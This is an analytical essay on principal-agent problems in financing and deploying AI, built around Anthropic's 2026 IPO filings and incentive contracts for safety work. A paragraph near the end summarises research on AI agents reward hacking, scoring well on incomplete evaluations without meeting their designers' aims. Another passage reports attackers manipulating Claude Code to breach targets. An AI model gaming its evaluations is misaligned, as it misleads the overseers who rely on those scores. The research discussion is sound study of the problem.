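# Principal-agent chains in AI investment and delegated safety effort

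## Who delegates to whom when AI is financed, built and deployed

A principal-agent relationship exists when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), who has its own interests and usually knows more about how the work is going. Economists have studied these relationships since the 1970s, at first mainly in companies, insurance and finance. The AI industry has a long chain of them. Savers give money to funds, funds buy shares in labs (the companies that train advanced AI models), and labs supply models to other companies that build products on them. At each step, one party relies on another for safety effort, meaning costly work that reduces the chance or size of harm, such as testing, safeguards, security or delay.

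Lawyers use "principal" and "agent" more narrowly than economists do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) discusses the economic theory alongside the common law of agency, under which both sides must consent and the agent acts under the principal's control. A pension saver has no such relationship with the people who test a model in San Francisco. The economic sense requires only that one party relies on another whose interests differ, so it covers people who have never met.

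### Hidden effort and what it costs

A homeowner who hires a roofer cannot tell from the ground whether he sealed the joints under the tiles, and sealing is slow, dull work. Economists call this problem moral hazard, in which an agent can skip effort because it is hidden. A manager at a lab who asks a team to search a new model for dangerous behaviour has the same problem, because she can learn little from the team's report about how hard they looked.

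The roofer's apprentice saw him leave the joints open, and a junior researcher may know that her team rushed a test. But a contract can depend only on what is verifiable, meaning what can be proved to an outsider such as a court or an auditor. If the apprentice's word would not settle the matter in court, the homeowner has to tie payment to something else, such as whether the roof leaks.

*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard principal-agent problem, which goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström. The principal chooses a payment rule based on an outcome both sides can observe, subject to two constraints. The agent must prefer the job to his next best option, and the effort the principal wants must be the effort that suits the agent best once he has the job.

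Invented numbers can illustrate the cost of the second constraint. Suppose sealing the joints costs the roofer $1,000 in effort and cuts the chance of a leak from 50% to 10%. The homeowner offers a sum that she pays only if the roof stays dry. Sealing raises his chance of collecting it from 50% to 90%, so he seals only if 40% of the sum covers his $1,000. The sum must therefore be at least $2,500, which means she pays at least $2,250 on average. The $1,250 above his cost is the agency rent, the extra amount a principal must pay because the effort is hidden.

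The rent would vanish if she could fine him. Suppose she pays $1,250 for a dry roof and collects $1,250 from him for a leaky one. The gap between the two outcomes is still $2,500, so a roofer who does not mind risk still seals, and his average pay falls to $1,000. But a roofer with no savings cannot pay the fine. He has limited liability, meaning he can lose no more than he has put in or owns. The same is true of a lab facing a claim larger than its assets, and of its shareholders, who can lose only what they paid for their shares. In a lab, the rent might be extra stock for a safety team, beyond what would compensate its members for the time and trouble of careful testing, so that they gain more by testing carefully than by testing superficially.

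### From savers to users

The upper links of the chain are easiest to see at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because in November 2026 it became the first standalone frontier lab to list its shares and had to publish its accounts. The base offering came to $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). The underwriters then exercised an option on a further 147 million shares, and Anthropic (2026) put the final public offering at $93.5 billion.

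Savers are at the top of the chain. Some bought shares directly through retail brokers, but a good deal of household money will arrive through funds. A Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*, said investors expected the stock to join indexes such as the Nasdaq 100 quickly. Anyone with money in a fund that tracks such an index would then own a little of Anthropic without having decided to. Savers who invest through a fund delegate to it the choice of companies and the use of any votes. They can see the fund's price, fees and holdings, but not whether anyone there has ever asked a lab about its testing, and an index fund can do its job without asking. Some holders of older stakes added another link to the chain by marketing them through special purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to hold an asset and sell interests in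 it.

Shareholders, including the funds, delegate oversight of the lab to its board. At Anthropic, shareholders other than the founders have little power to insist on anything, because the founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary vote. The information shareholders get is mostly financial. Revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported from the filing, and computing power cost $8.95 billion in the first half. Anthropic treats that computing power as one pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company's main costs fall under cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing, so shareholders cannot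 use these figures to calculate what it spends on safety. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the company's warning to shareholders that "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose."

The board leaves the daily running of the company to managers, who ordinarily also judge whether a model is safe enough to release. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic says it makes this judgement regularly. Directors see the information managers give them and can ask for more if they know what to ask for.

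Managers in turn delegate the testing to safety staff. They can see whether the staff's report came in on time and what problems it lists, but if it lists none, they can't tell from the report whether the model is sound or the search was shallow. Staff also have a complaint about managers, who control how much time they get for testing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic conceded in the filing that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

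AI labs and deploying firms, which build a lab's model into their own products or operations, rely on each other. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and many of them are deploying firms. A deploying firm can measure price, speed and the quality of answers on its own tasks, but it cannot see how the lab trained the model or any tests the lab did not disclose. The lab relies on the deploying firm to know its customers and leave safeguards switched on. Anthropic warns that customer checks vary with the channel through which people reach the model. These channels include cloud companies such as Microsoft, which sells Claude to its own business customers.

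The user at the bottom of the chain sees only the product. If that product is an AI agent, software that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, the user also becomes a principal and the software their agent. Kolt imagines somebody who tells such a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which methods the user would accept or when the system should stop and ask. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies, will work well on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at a speed and scale people cannot follow.

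### Why safety is harder to verify than revenue

Auditors check revenue against invoices and bank records, and quarterly figures come out within weeks. Benchmark scores are nearly as easy to check, because anyone with access to a model can run it on a public set of test questions and compare the result with the lab's claim. Safety effort is harder to observe, and outsiders mostly have to infer it from whether harm happened, which is a poor guide.

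Serious harm is rare, so an investor learns little about how careful a lab is from a year without an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful lab has a 1% chance of a grave accident each year and a careless lab has a 3% chance. An investor who starts out 50% confident that her lab is careful should be about 50.5% confident after one year without an accident, and about 55% confident after ten. She would learn more from an accident in the first year, but only after the damage was done, and there would still be a 25% chance that the lab was careful and had been unlucky.

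Harm can also occur long after someone skips the work that would have prevented it. Anthropic uses its models to help build later ones, and it warns that flaws could pass from one generation to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". By the time such a flaw becomes apparent, the people who skipped a test may have changed jobs, and those who held shares then may have sold them.

It can also be hard to tell who caused a harm. Anthropic states in its filing that in September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and succeeded in a few cases. One could blame the attackers, the tool's safeguards or the defences of the organisations they breached. Nobody can rerun the episode with twice the safety effort to see how much difference it would have made, so a court would also have difficulty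 apportioning blame.

Testing before release does not wait for harm, but it is a limited check on a lab's safety effort because the lab usually chooses what to test for, writes the test, runs it and decides what counts as a pass. Outsiders can verify the number of safety staff, the date of a release and the existence of a published report, but a lab can supply all of these without taking much care over safety. A promise to be careful is even harder to enforce. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026), but no court could determine how long that is.

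The rules on selling shares fill little of this gap, because a prospectus is meant to protect the people buying the shares. Anthropic devoted nearly a third of its 335-page filing to risks, but Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing included little about the risks to everyone else.

### A chain and a crowd

The links described so far form a chain, in which each principal is also the agent of the one above. In common agency, by contrast, several principals share one agent at the same time. Kurz and colleagues draw this distinction for a wealth manager who delegates work to an AI system. The manager is the client's agent and the system's principal, so the client's wishes reach the system only through the manager.

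Information is prone to being lost as it passes down a chain. Kurz and colleagues simulated eight decisions drawn from four invented clients and altered what the system learned about each. Leaving out the client's liabilities led to two choices that breached the client's need for ready cash. Leaving out the manager's own terms led to two that exceeded the manager's capacity, and passing on the wrong balance between the two parties' interests changed four choices, though none of these broke a rule. In every case the software had optimised the instructions it received. The interests of the manager, as the middle party, also affected the choices when the information was complete. In six of the eight decisions the system picked a higher tier of service than the one best for the client, which cost the client €1,178 to €2,264 and gained the manager €3,062 to €10,381. The researchers made up the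 clients, the balance of interests and the growth scenarios, so the results illustrate a mechanism but do not show how often it operates in wealth management, let alone in an AI lab.

In common agency, one agent acts for several principals. Each principal's message may arrive intact, but the agent has reason to favour whichever principal pays most for something measurable. Each principal also benefits from any inspection that another pays for, so it may leave the inspecting to the others.

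Anthropic has both arrangements. Alongside its public offering, it sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven companies. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and TSMC $500 million, according to Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026). Not all of this was new investment, since Google was funding part of an earlier commitment. Most of the seven are strategic investors, meaning shareholders that also supply the lab, distribute its models, buy from it or compete with it. Google and Microsoft do all four, as does Amazon, an earlier backer that was not among the seven. Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus seen by Reuters that the incentives of these three "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

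Broadcom has the most complicated position, because it supplies chips and networking equipment that Anthropic leases and now also owns shares in Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, if Anthropic stops paying on one $63 billion leasing deal, Broadcom must cover part of the lenders' loss, up to about $43 billion. Under a separate agreement, Anthropic may cover lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can turn into shares. The notes carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. The parties could write revenue into the contract because it is verifiable. The higher rate would apply even if Anthropic missed the conditions because it held back a model for safety reasons and lost sales.

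Customers also put pressure on AI developers. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without restriction. Amodei refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. This dispute doesn't fit in a principal-agent chain, because the Pentagon was neither above nor below the shareholders.

### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

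The suppliers' influence depends partly on how much Anthropic has promised to pay them, and published totals range from about $450 billion to more than $900 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reports the Wall Street Journal's figures, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports MarketWatch's, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports an early count by Fortune. Anthropic left its own total blank in its first public filing. That total appeared on 2 November, and Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) breaks it down.

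| Total | What it counts | Where reported |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years | Asianet Newsable |
| At least $518 billion | Planned spending with six partners over a decade | CNA |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 | UA.News |
| About $800 billion | Reporters' own sums, with firm and possible spending mixed in MarketWatch's $807 billion | Tom's Hardware, IBTimes UK |
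| $895.4 billion | Company total of purchase commitments and leases, 2 November | Infobae |
| $900.9 billion | The same total, updated on 10 November | Observer |

Most of the differences have ordinary explanations. The $450 billion figure seems to leave out more than $160 billion of chip leases through Broadcom. Adding them gives about $610 billion, which fits the "over $600 billion" that Asianet Newsable also reports. The deals also grew between the September draft and the November filing. The minimum owed to Google rose from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion, and the possible spending with SpaceX's AI unit rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion.

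The company's own total of $895.4 billion is the best figure for most purposes, but not all of it is firm. About $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, which leaves roughly $680 billion. The total excludes another $125–150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. The $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030 is close to the Journal's $450 billion, but the two figures measure different things.

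Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses their capacity. But 79% of its revenue comes from customers who pay by usage. If it withdrew a model for several months to make it safer, it would lose much of the income from that model and still have to make most of its payments.

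## Paying for safety effort that cannot be verified, through one link and then two

The roof in the earlier example leaked half the time when the roofer skipped the joints, so a dry roof was fair evidence that he had sealed them. A year without a serious AI accident is much weaker evidence of care, so an investor who bases a lab's pay on such years has to offer a lot of money. The simple calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much, first with one agent and then with two. It does not estimate what any lab earns.

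### One investor, one lab

Suppose an investor wants a lab to do a year of safety work that costs the lab c = 10 (in millions of dollars). The chance of a year without serious harm is pH = 0.99 with the work and pL = 0.95 without it. The investor cannot see whether the lab does the work, but everyone can see whether serious harm occurs, and a court would accept the evidence. The lab has no savings to pay a fine, so the investor's harshest penalty is to pay it nothing.

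She offers a bonus b for a harm-free year and nothing after a harmful one. A lab that does the work expects pH·b − c on average, and a lab that skips it expects pL·b. The lab will do the work only if

pH·b − c ≥ pL·b, which means b ≥ c/(pH − pL).

The smallest bonus that gets the lab to do the work is 10/0.04, or 250. A lab that does the work collects the bonus in 99 years out of 100, so its expected pay is c·pH/(pH − pL), or 247.5. The work costs 10, which leaves an agency rent of 237.5. The lab could expect the same amount if it skipped the work, because it would still have a quiet year and collect the bonus 95% of the time. To get the work done, the investor has to leave the lab at least that well off.

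The expected pay is high because the gap between 0.99 and 0.95 is small. If the work cut the chance of harm from 50% to 10%, as it did for the roofer, the expected pay would be only 22.5. If it cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.1%, the expected pay would be 2,497.5. In each case the work costs 10 and removes four-fifths of the risk.

The investor may well decide that safety is not worth buying at this price. Suppose a harmful year would cost her H, so the work saves her 4% of H on average. If she could verify the work, she would pay for it whenever H was above 250. Because she cannot, she will pay only if H is above 6,187.5. For any loss between those two figures, the lab skips work that costs less than the harm it would prevent. The model therefore implies that investors will seldom offer safety bonuses, not that labs will grow rich on them.

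She can save a lot by promising a single payment after ten harm-free years and nothing before then. A payment of about 368 is enough to keep the lab working on safety from the first year, and she expects to pay about 333 for the decade, compared with 2,475 for ten annual bonuses. She saves because the same payment motivates every year's work, so the lab earns the rent of 237.5 once instead of ten times. But the lab has to be able to wait and has to trust her to pay. There is also about a 10% chance of an accident during the decade, after which the lab has nothing left to gain from safety work and stops doing it.

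These results assume that the work is all or nothing, that both parties know the odds and care only about their average payoffs, and that the lab has no better use for its time. They also assume that the lab loses nothing when harm occurs, which is the least realistic assumption. If an accident would cost the lab 100 in lost sales, a bonus of 150 would be enough, and a lab that stood to lose 250 would need no bonus.

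### A developer that can bear losses

As with the roofer, the lab earns a rent only because it cannot pay a fine. If it could, the investor could pay it 12.5 after a harm-free year and fine it 237.5 after a harmful one, and the lab's expected pay would be exactly 10. If the lab could pay only a smaller fine, the investor would save the amount of that fine. For example, if the lab could pay a fine of 100, its expected pay would fall from 247.5 to 147.5.

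Harris and Raviv (1979) showed more generally that a principal gains nothing by monitoring the actions of a risk-neutral agent (one that cares only about its average payoff), because a suitable payment rule already solves the problem.

*A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024) applies the textbook argument to a user who relies on an AI developer. The developer chooses between high and low "ethical alignment", meaning how much effort it puts into making its system follow ethical principles. High alignment costs the developer more and makes large benefits to the user more likely, though the benefits also depend on luck. The user is risk-neutral.

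If the principal can observe the level of alignment, she can write it into the contract. A developer that dislikes risk should then get a fixed fee, since there is no reason to expose it to luck. If she can't observe the level but the developer is risk-neutral, she can do equally well by letting the developer keep the whole benefit in exchange for a fixed sum paid to her. The developer then bears all the gains and losses from its effort, so it chooses the level that gives the largest total benefit after costs.

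Suppose, with the earlier odds, that the system is worth 1,000 to the user in a harm-free year and nothing in a harmful one. The developer collects the 1,000 in each harm-free year and pays the user 980 every year. The safety work raises the developer's expected takings by 40 and costs 10, so the developer does the work and breaks even on average. The user receives 980, the same amount she would have if she could watch the developer and pay it 10 for the work.

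In a harmful year, however, the developer owes 980 and receives nothing. Yoo and Giannetti's result depends on their assumption that there is no limit on what the developer can lose. If the developer has no savings, the user must again pay a bonus of 250, which leaves her 742.5 on average. She would do better to skip the safety work and average 950.

The result also depends on the developer's attitude to risk. A developer that has savings but dislikes risk will want extra pay for exposing those savings to an accident it might have done nothing to cause. The user can shrink the gap in the developer's pay between good and bad years, but if she removes it, the developer has no reason to make the effort. Yoo and Giannetti say this causes a loss, but they do not solve that case.

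They conclude that users share responsibility for ethical AI and should monitor the systems they use. This may be good advice, but it does not follow from the model, in which the user only sets the payment. The model also leaves out harm to third parties, so the best contract for the user and developer could still harm someone else.

### Evidence that falls short of proof

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked what kind of extra evidence about effort would help a principal whose agent dislikes risk. If she ties his pay to results, she has to compensate him for the risk of bad luck, so she would like to know more about his effort before she pays him.

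His answer was that any evidence that is informative about effort helps, however noisy it is. Evidence is uninformative only if the result already contains everything it could add. Let x be the result, y the extra evidence and a the agent's effort. Then y is worthless when the joint probability of x and y can be split into two factors, g(x, y)·h(x, a), because effort appears only in the factor that leaves y out. In every other case, some contract that uses y makes both parties better off, provided that y costs nothing to collect.

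In Holmström's example, a repairman maintains a machine that can break down because of a part he looks after or one outside his control. An owner who finds out which part failed can pay him more when the failure was not his fault, and can then motivate him at lower cost. Similarly, an investor would benefit from knowing whether attackers got past a lab's safeguards or stole a customer's password.

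The theorem doesn't establish that a signal is worth the cost of collecting it. Holmström pointed out that principals can economise by checking only after bad results or at random. If penalties can be high enough, even a very small chance of a precise check will deter an agent from shirking. But a high penalty won't deter a lab with nothing to lose, and in the one-link example the lab already receives nothing after an accident. An inquiry at that point could strengthen the lab's incentives only by rewarding it if it turned out to have been careful.

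### An investor, a lab and a deploying firm

Now suppose the safety work falls to a deploying firm, which might have to check who its customers are and what they do with the product. The investor pays the lab, and the lab pays the firm. In practice money mostly goes from deploying firms to labs, so the lab's payment could be a rebate on the price of its model. The investor cannot see the work or what the lab has promised the firm. The lab cannot see the work either, and neither the lab nor the firm can pay a fine.

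The lab can get the work done by promising the firm 250 for a harm-free year. It can also promise nothing and hope that no harm occurs. If the investor offers the lab a bonus B for a harm-free year, a lab that passes on 250 expects 0.99 × (B − 250), and one that passes on nothing expects 0.95 × B. It will pass on the 250 only if

0.04 × B ≥ 247.5, which means B ≥ 6,187.5.

The investor's expected payment is 99% of that, or about 6,126. The general formula is c·(pH/(pH − pL))². The ratio is squared because the lab's payment to the firm is itself a hidden effort. That payment costs the lab 247.5 on average, and the investor has to pay 24.75 times the cost of any effort she can't see. Of the 6,126, the work costs 10, the firm keeps 237.5 as rent, and the lab, which has done no safety work, keeps the remaining 5,878.

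| Chance of harm without and with the work | Expected pay, one link | Expected pay, two links |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 22.5 | 50.6 |
| 5% and 1% | 247.5 | 6,126 |
| 0.5% and 0.1% | 2,497.5 | 623,751 |

The second link roughly doubles the price at the roofer's odds and multiplies it by about 250 when harm is rarest. A third link, such as a fund between savers and the lab, would raise the price at the middle odds to about 152,000. With two links at those odds, the investor would buy safety work that costs 10 only if she stood to lose more than about 153,000 from a harmful year.

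The price falls back to 247.5 if the investor can see the contract between the lab and the firm and reimburse what the lab pays under it. The lab signs a promise to pay the firm 250 for a harm-free year, and the investor refunds that payment when it falls due. The lab neither gains nor loses, so a token fee is enough to persuade it to sign. The firm has the same incentive as before and does the work. The investor still pays the firm's rent because she still cannot see the work.

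If the lab were rich, the investor could keep the bonus at 6,187.5 and charge the lab 5,878 in advance for the chance to earn it, which would bring her net cost back to 247.5. If the lab took over the deploying firm and acted as a single agent, there would again be only one link to pay for. But the firm's workers would then be the lab's employees, and the lab's managers would have to motivate them.

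The two-link example keeps the assumptions of the one-link case and adds three more: the lab makes no safety effort itself, the investor cannot contract with the firm directly, and nobody makes secret payments.

### What economists know about delegated contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem in purchasing, where a buyer hires a main contractor who hires a subcontractor. *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (Mookherjee, 2006) surveys this work, most of which concerns hidden information rather than hidden effort. Each supplier knows its own costs, but the party that hires it does not. The subcontractor can charge more than its costs because the main contractor cannot check them. The main contractor then adds its own margin because the buyer cannot check what the subcontractor charged. Mookherjee calls this "double marginalization of rents". The main contractor also keeps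 too much of the work, because its profit rises with its share of the work.

Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, found that a buyer can delegate in this way and lose nothing if she monitors enough and the contracts are signed in the right order. Mookherjee's survey sets out the conditions. The buyer must observe either what the main contractor pays the subcontractor or how much of the work the main contractor does itself. She must sign with the main contractor before it deals with the subcontractor. The main contractor must be risk-neutral and able to bear losses, so that she can charge it in advance for the profit it will make from its private knowledge. With few exceptions, delegation costs her something if any of these conditions fails.

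The chain from investors to deploying firms fits all of these conditions poorly. Shareholders don't ordinarily see a lab's contracts with its customers. Someone who bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 did so after the company had signed up thousands of businesses, so the contracts lower in the chain came before hers. And a lab can't bear losses larger than its assets. Mookherjee thinks the conditions are most plausible when the main contractor is a large, wealthy firm, and less plausible inside companies, where managers dislike risk and own relatively little.

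Applying this theory to safety work requires care because it was built for a different problem. *Hierarchic contracting*, a paper about hidden effort, points out that much of the literature on hierarchies, including the 1995 article, deals with hidden information. In the two-link example, everyone knows that the work costs 10, so the investor needs only a visible contract or a rich lab. If the deploying firm also had private knowledge of what its safeguards cost, the investor would generally need all of Mookherjee's conditions.

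In theory, an investor can always do at least as well by contracting with everyone herself as by delegating, provided that communication is free, nobody colludes and she can commit to her promises. But an index fund cannot negotiate safeguards with 12,000 companies. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1997), in *Contract Complexity, Incentives and the Value of Delegation*, found that a principal who delegates contracting to a manager loses some control but gets decisions that respond better to what the manager knows, and that the gain is sometimes larger than the loss. A lab has this kind of knowledge if it can tell a hospital's needs from a toy company's.

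Delegation can also help when agents cannot see one another's contracts. Buffa, Liu and White study a team whose members work harder if they believe their colleagues have good reason to work too. Letting one member set the others' pay never helps when all contracts are public, but it can raise effort when contracts are private, because a leader who sets everyone's bonuses knows they are large enough to motivate the team. The leader also takes too much of the money, as the lab does in the two-link example.

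### Secret payments

Reimbursement works only if the contract the investor sees is the real one. Suppose the lab shows her a promise to pay the firm 250 but secretly arranges to get nearly all of it back. The firm accepts because the lab could easily hire another. The firm then has no reason to do the safety work, and the investor pays 237.5 on average for nothing. If the lab is free to make such deals, she again has to offer 6,187.5 before the lab will let the firm keep the 250. Mookherjee describes a similar weakness in purchasing, where a buyer who subsidises subcontracting gives the main contractor a reason to exaggerate the cost of subcontracting.

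In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) made collusion the central theme of a theory of organisations. He argued that when a principal relies on a supervisor to report on an agent, coalitions between people lower down can greatly reduce both supervisory effort and the information that reaches the top. In the example, a deploying firm that skipped its work would still expect 237.5 if nobody reported it, so it could promise part of this to a supervisor who kept quiet. A supervisor who would earn little by reporting the firm has reason to accept.

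An agent can collude with a supervisor before the supervisor has found anything, by paying them not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, and found that the principal can ignore it when supervision is cheap and likely to turn up information. Searching an advanced model for dangerous behaviour is often expensive and unlikely to turn up information, so an investor has more reason to worry that a supervisor will agree not to search.

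Removing the middle party does not always prevent harm from collusion. *Collusion and Delegation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) showed that when limits on communication force a principal to treat her agents alike, colluding agents can exploit her even if she contracts with each directly. Delegation, which puts one agent in charge of bargaining with the other, can reduce or avoid the damage. An investor would therefore need to know who can make secret deals with whom before deciding to shorten the chain.

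### Paying for capability when safety is unmeasured

The examples so far involved only safety work. A lab also makes its models more capable, and benchmarks and revenue measure this fairly well. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that strong rewards for a well-measured task can do harm when the same people have another task that nobody can measure.

Their main example is teaching. If a school pays teachers according to pupils' scores on tests of basic skills, the teachers will spend more time on those skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. A fixed salary may then be better for the pupils, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly and teachers respond strongly to money.

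The reasoning is easy to follow in a simple case. Let B1 be the value to the principal of an extra day spent on capability, and B2 the value of an extra day spent on safety. Let k be the number of safety days that the team gives up for each extra day it spends on capability. If the team is risk-neutral, or the measure of capability is exact, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per day of capability work reduces to

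reward = B1 − k·B2.

Suppose a day of capability work is worth 10 and displaces half a day of safety work. If a day of safety work is worth 8, the best reward for capability is 6, compared with 10 if capability were the only task. If a day of safety work is worth 30, the formula gives −5, which means penalising good benchmark scores. A team could easily avoid this penalty by holding back its model's performance, so in practice the best the principal can do is offer no reward for capability.

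If the team finds a day of capability work exactly as tiring as a day of safety work, then on a fixed salary it doesn't mind how it divides its time, and it will follow a request to spend 60 days on capability and 40 on safety. But if it is offered even a small bonus for capability alone, it does best to spend all 100 days on capability. Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners seldom promise a builder a bonus for finishing on time. A builder who hurried to earn it would neglect the details that are hard to put in a contract.

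The argument depends on people doing some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. Holmström and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy their jobs up to a point and need incentives only to work beyond that point. This assumption seems reasonable for researchers who chose to work on safety. If a team would never test a model unless paid to, lower rewards for capability would reduce its capability work without increasing its safety testing.

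Holmström and Milgrom cite evidence from ordinary companies that is consistent with their theory but does not test it directly. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents when they found individual sales hard to measure. In fast-food chains, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The theory attributes this difference to ownership. A franchisee who ruins her restaurant's reputation loses part of her own investment, so the chain can let her focus on sales, but a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might let the restaurant deteriorate. This evidence does not establish that weaker rewards would make an AI lab safer.

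Another remedy is to separate the tasks. Holmström and Milgrom found that a principal should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and give strong incentives only to the first. A lab could pay engineers for faster models and pay its testers a fixed salary. The tasks of the executive who decides when to release a model are harder to separate, because each extra week of testing delays sales by a week. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a similar shift in his own work, from pay for performance to the many non-financial ways firms shape incentives.

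AI models can respond to incomplete measures much as teachers do. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI agents that developers train with evaluations. Reward hacking means scoring well on an evaluation without doing what its designers wanted. In the paper's model, the agent's work has many qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the agent has limited computing resources to divide among them. The agent's behaviour depends partly on the score and partly on the designers' real aims. If the score has half the influence, an unmeasured quality gets only half its proper weight, so the agent puts too little effort into it.

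They argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain more tools, because each tool can interact with every other. Suppose every tool and every pair of tools adds one quality that matters. Ten tools then give 55 qualities, and a hundred tools give 5,050. Evaluators who could check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with ten tools and about 10% with a hundred. The weak point in this argument is that it doesn't account for how much each quality matters. If most pairs of tools hardly affect each other, evaluators could ignore thousands of these qualities and lose little.

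Investors have less control over a lab's incentives than developers have over what they reward when training a model. Even if Anthropic's board put every manager on a fixed salary, the company would still earn more by releasing a capable model early than by testing it for another three months, because most of its revenue depends on usage.

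## What investors gain from caution, and how rivalry changes it

The investor in the earlier examples wanted safety work but had trouble getting it done. Real shareholders may not want it, because limited liability spares them from paying for most of the harm a reckless lab can do to other people.

### Why shareholders may prefer too much risk

Suppose a small lab can choose between two plans, with invented figures. The cautious plan makes the lab worth $60 million for certain. The fast plan has a 90% chance of making it worth $80 million and a 10% chance of destroying it and doing $500 million of harm to others.

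Shareholders expect 0.9 × 80, or 72, from the fast plan, so they prefer it to the cautious one. If it goes wrong, they lose only their shares. Society also bears the harm, which is 50 on average, so the fast plan is worth only 22 to society. Better incentives for managers would not help here, because a manager who did exactly what the shareholders wanted would choose the fast plan.

Shareholders would also accept more danger than society would. They would take the fast plan as long as the chance of disaster was below 25%, while the limit for society is about 3.4%.

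Debt makes shareholders even more willing to take risks. If the lab owes 50 to lenders, the cautious plan leaves shareholders with 10, while the fast plan leaves them with 30 if it succeeds, or 27 on average. They would now accept up to a two-thirds chance of disaster. The lenders would prefer caution, because they get 50 under either plan unless the lab fails. Long-term purchase commitments like Anthropic's can have a similar effect, because shareholders do not have to pay them if the company collapses.

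### Investors who own other things

A shareholder with a broad portfolio may prefer caution, because a disaster at the lab could damage her other investments. Suppose she holds 5% of the lab. The fast plan gains her 5% of 12, or 0.6. If her other assets bear a share s of the harm, the fast plan also costs her 50 × s on average. She prefers caution if her other assets bear more than 1.2% of the harm, because 50 × s then exceeds 0.6.

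That threshold seems easy for a large index fund to meet. A fund that owned 5% of every company would meet it if more than 24% of the harm fell on companies. But the fund would not meet it if the harm were mostly deaths, or costs to governments and households, because these barely affect share prices. A venture capital fund that owns 5% of the lab and a few dozen software startups might not meet it either.

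The share of the harm that an investor's other assets must bear before she objects to the fast plan also depends on the chance of disaster. If that chance were 1% instead of 10%, the plan would gain the same investor 0.96, and she would object only if her other assets bore more than 19% of the harm. Two investors with identical portfolios could therefore disagree about the plan simply because they had different views of how dangerous it was, and neither can observe the safety effort that would help settle the question.

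Even an investor who objects may leave other shareholders to persuade the lab, just as principals who share an agent may each leave the inspecting to the others.

### Do venture capitalists restrain founders or push them?

Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies and hope to sell them for much more, supplied part of the early money for AI labs. In *Vanderbilt Law Professor co-authors paper describing change in VCs approach to risk*, Ballard (2024) summarises the traditional view that they restrain founders by sitting on company boards, paying out their investment in stages, and replacing founders with outside executives when a company begins to grow. Each practice addresses the problem that founders know more about their companies than investors do. An investor who pays in stages, for example, can stop paying if she dislikes what she learns.

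*Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) argues that this view no longer describes what venture capitalists do. It points out that investors have been giving founders more shares and more control and promising not to replace them, while startups defy regulators and run up billion-dollar losses. Some investors have a policy of never removing a founder, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Have Venture Capitalists Become So Founder Friendly*. Investors who mainly wanted to restrain founders would be unlikely to give up the power to dismiss them.

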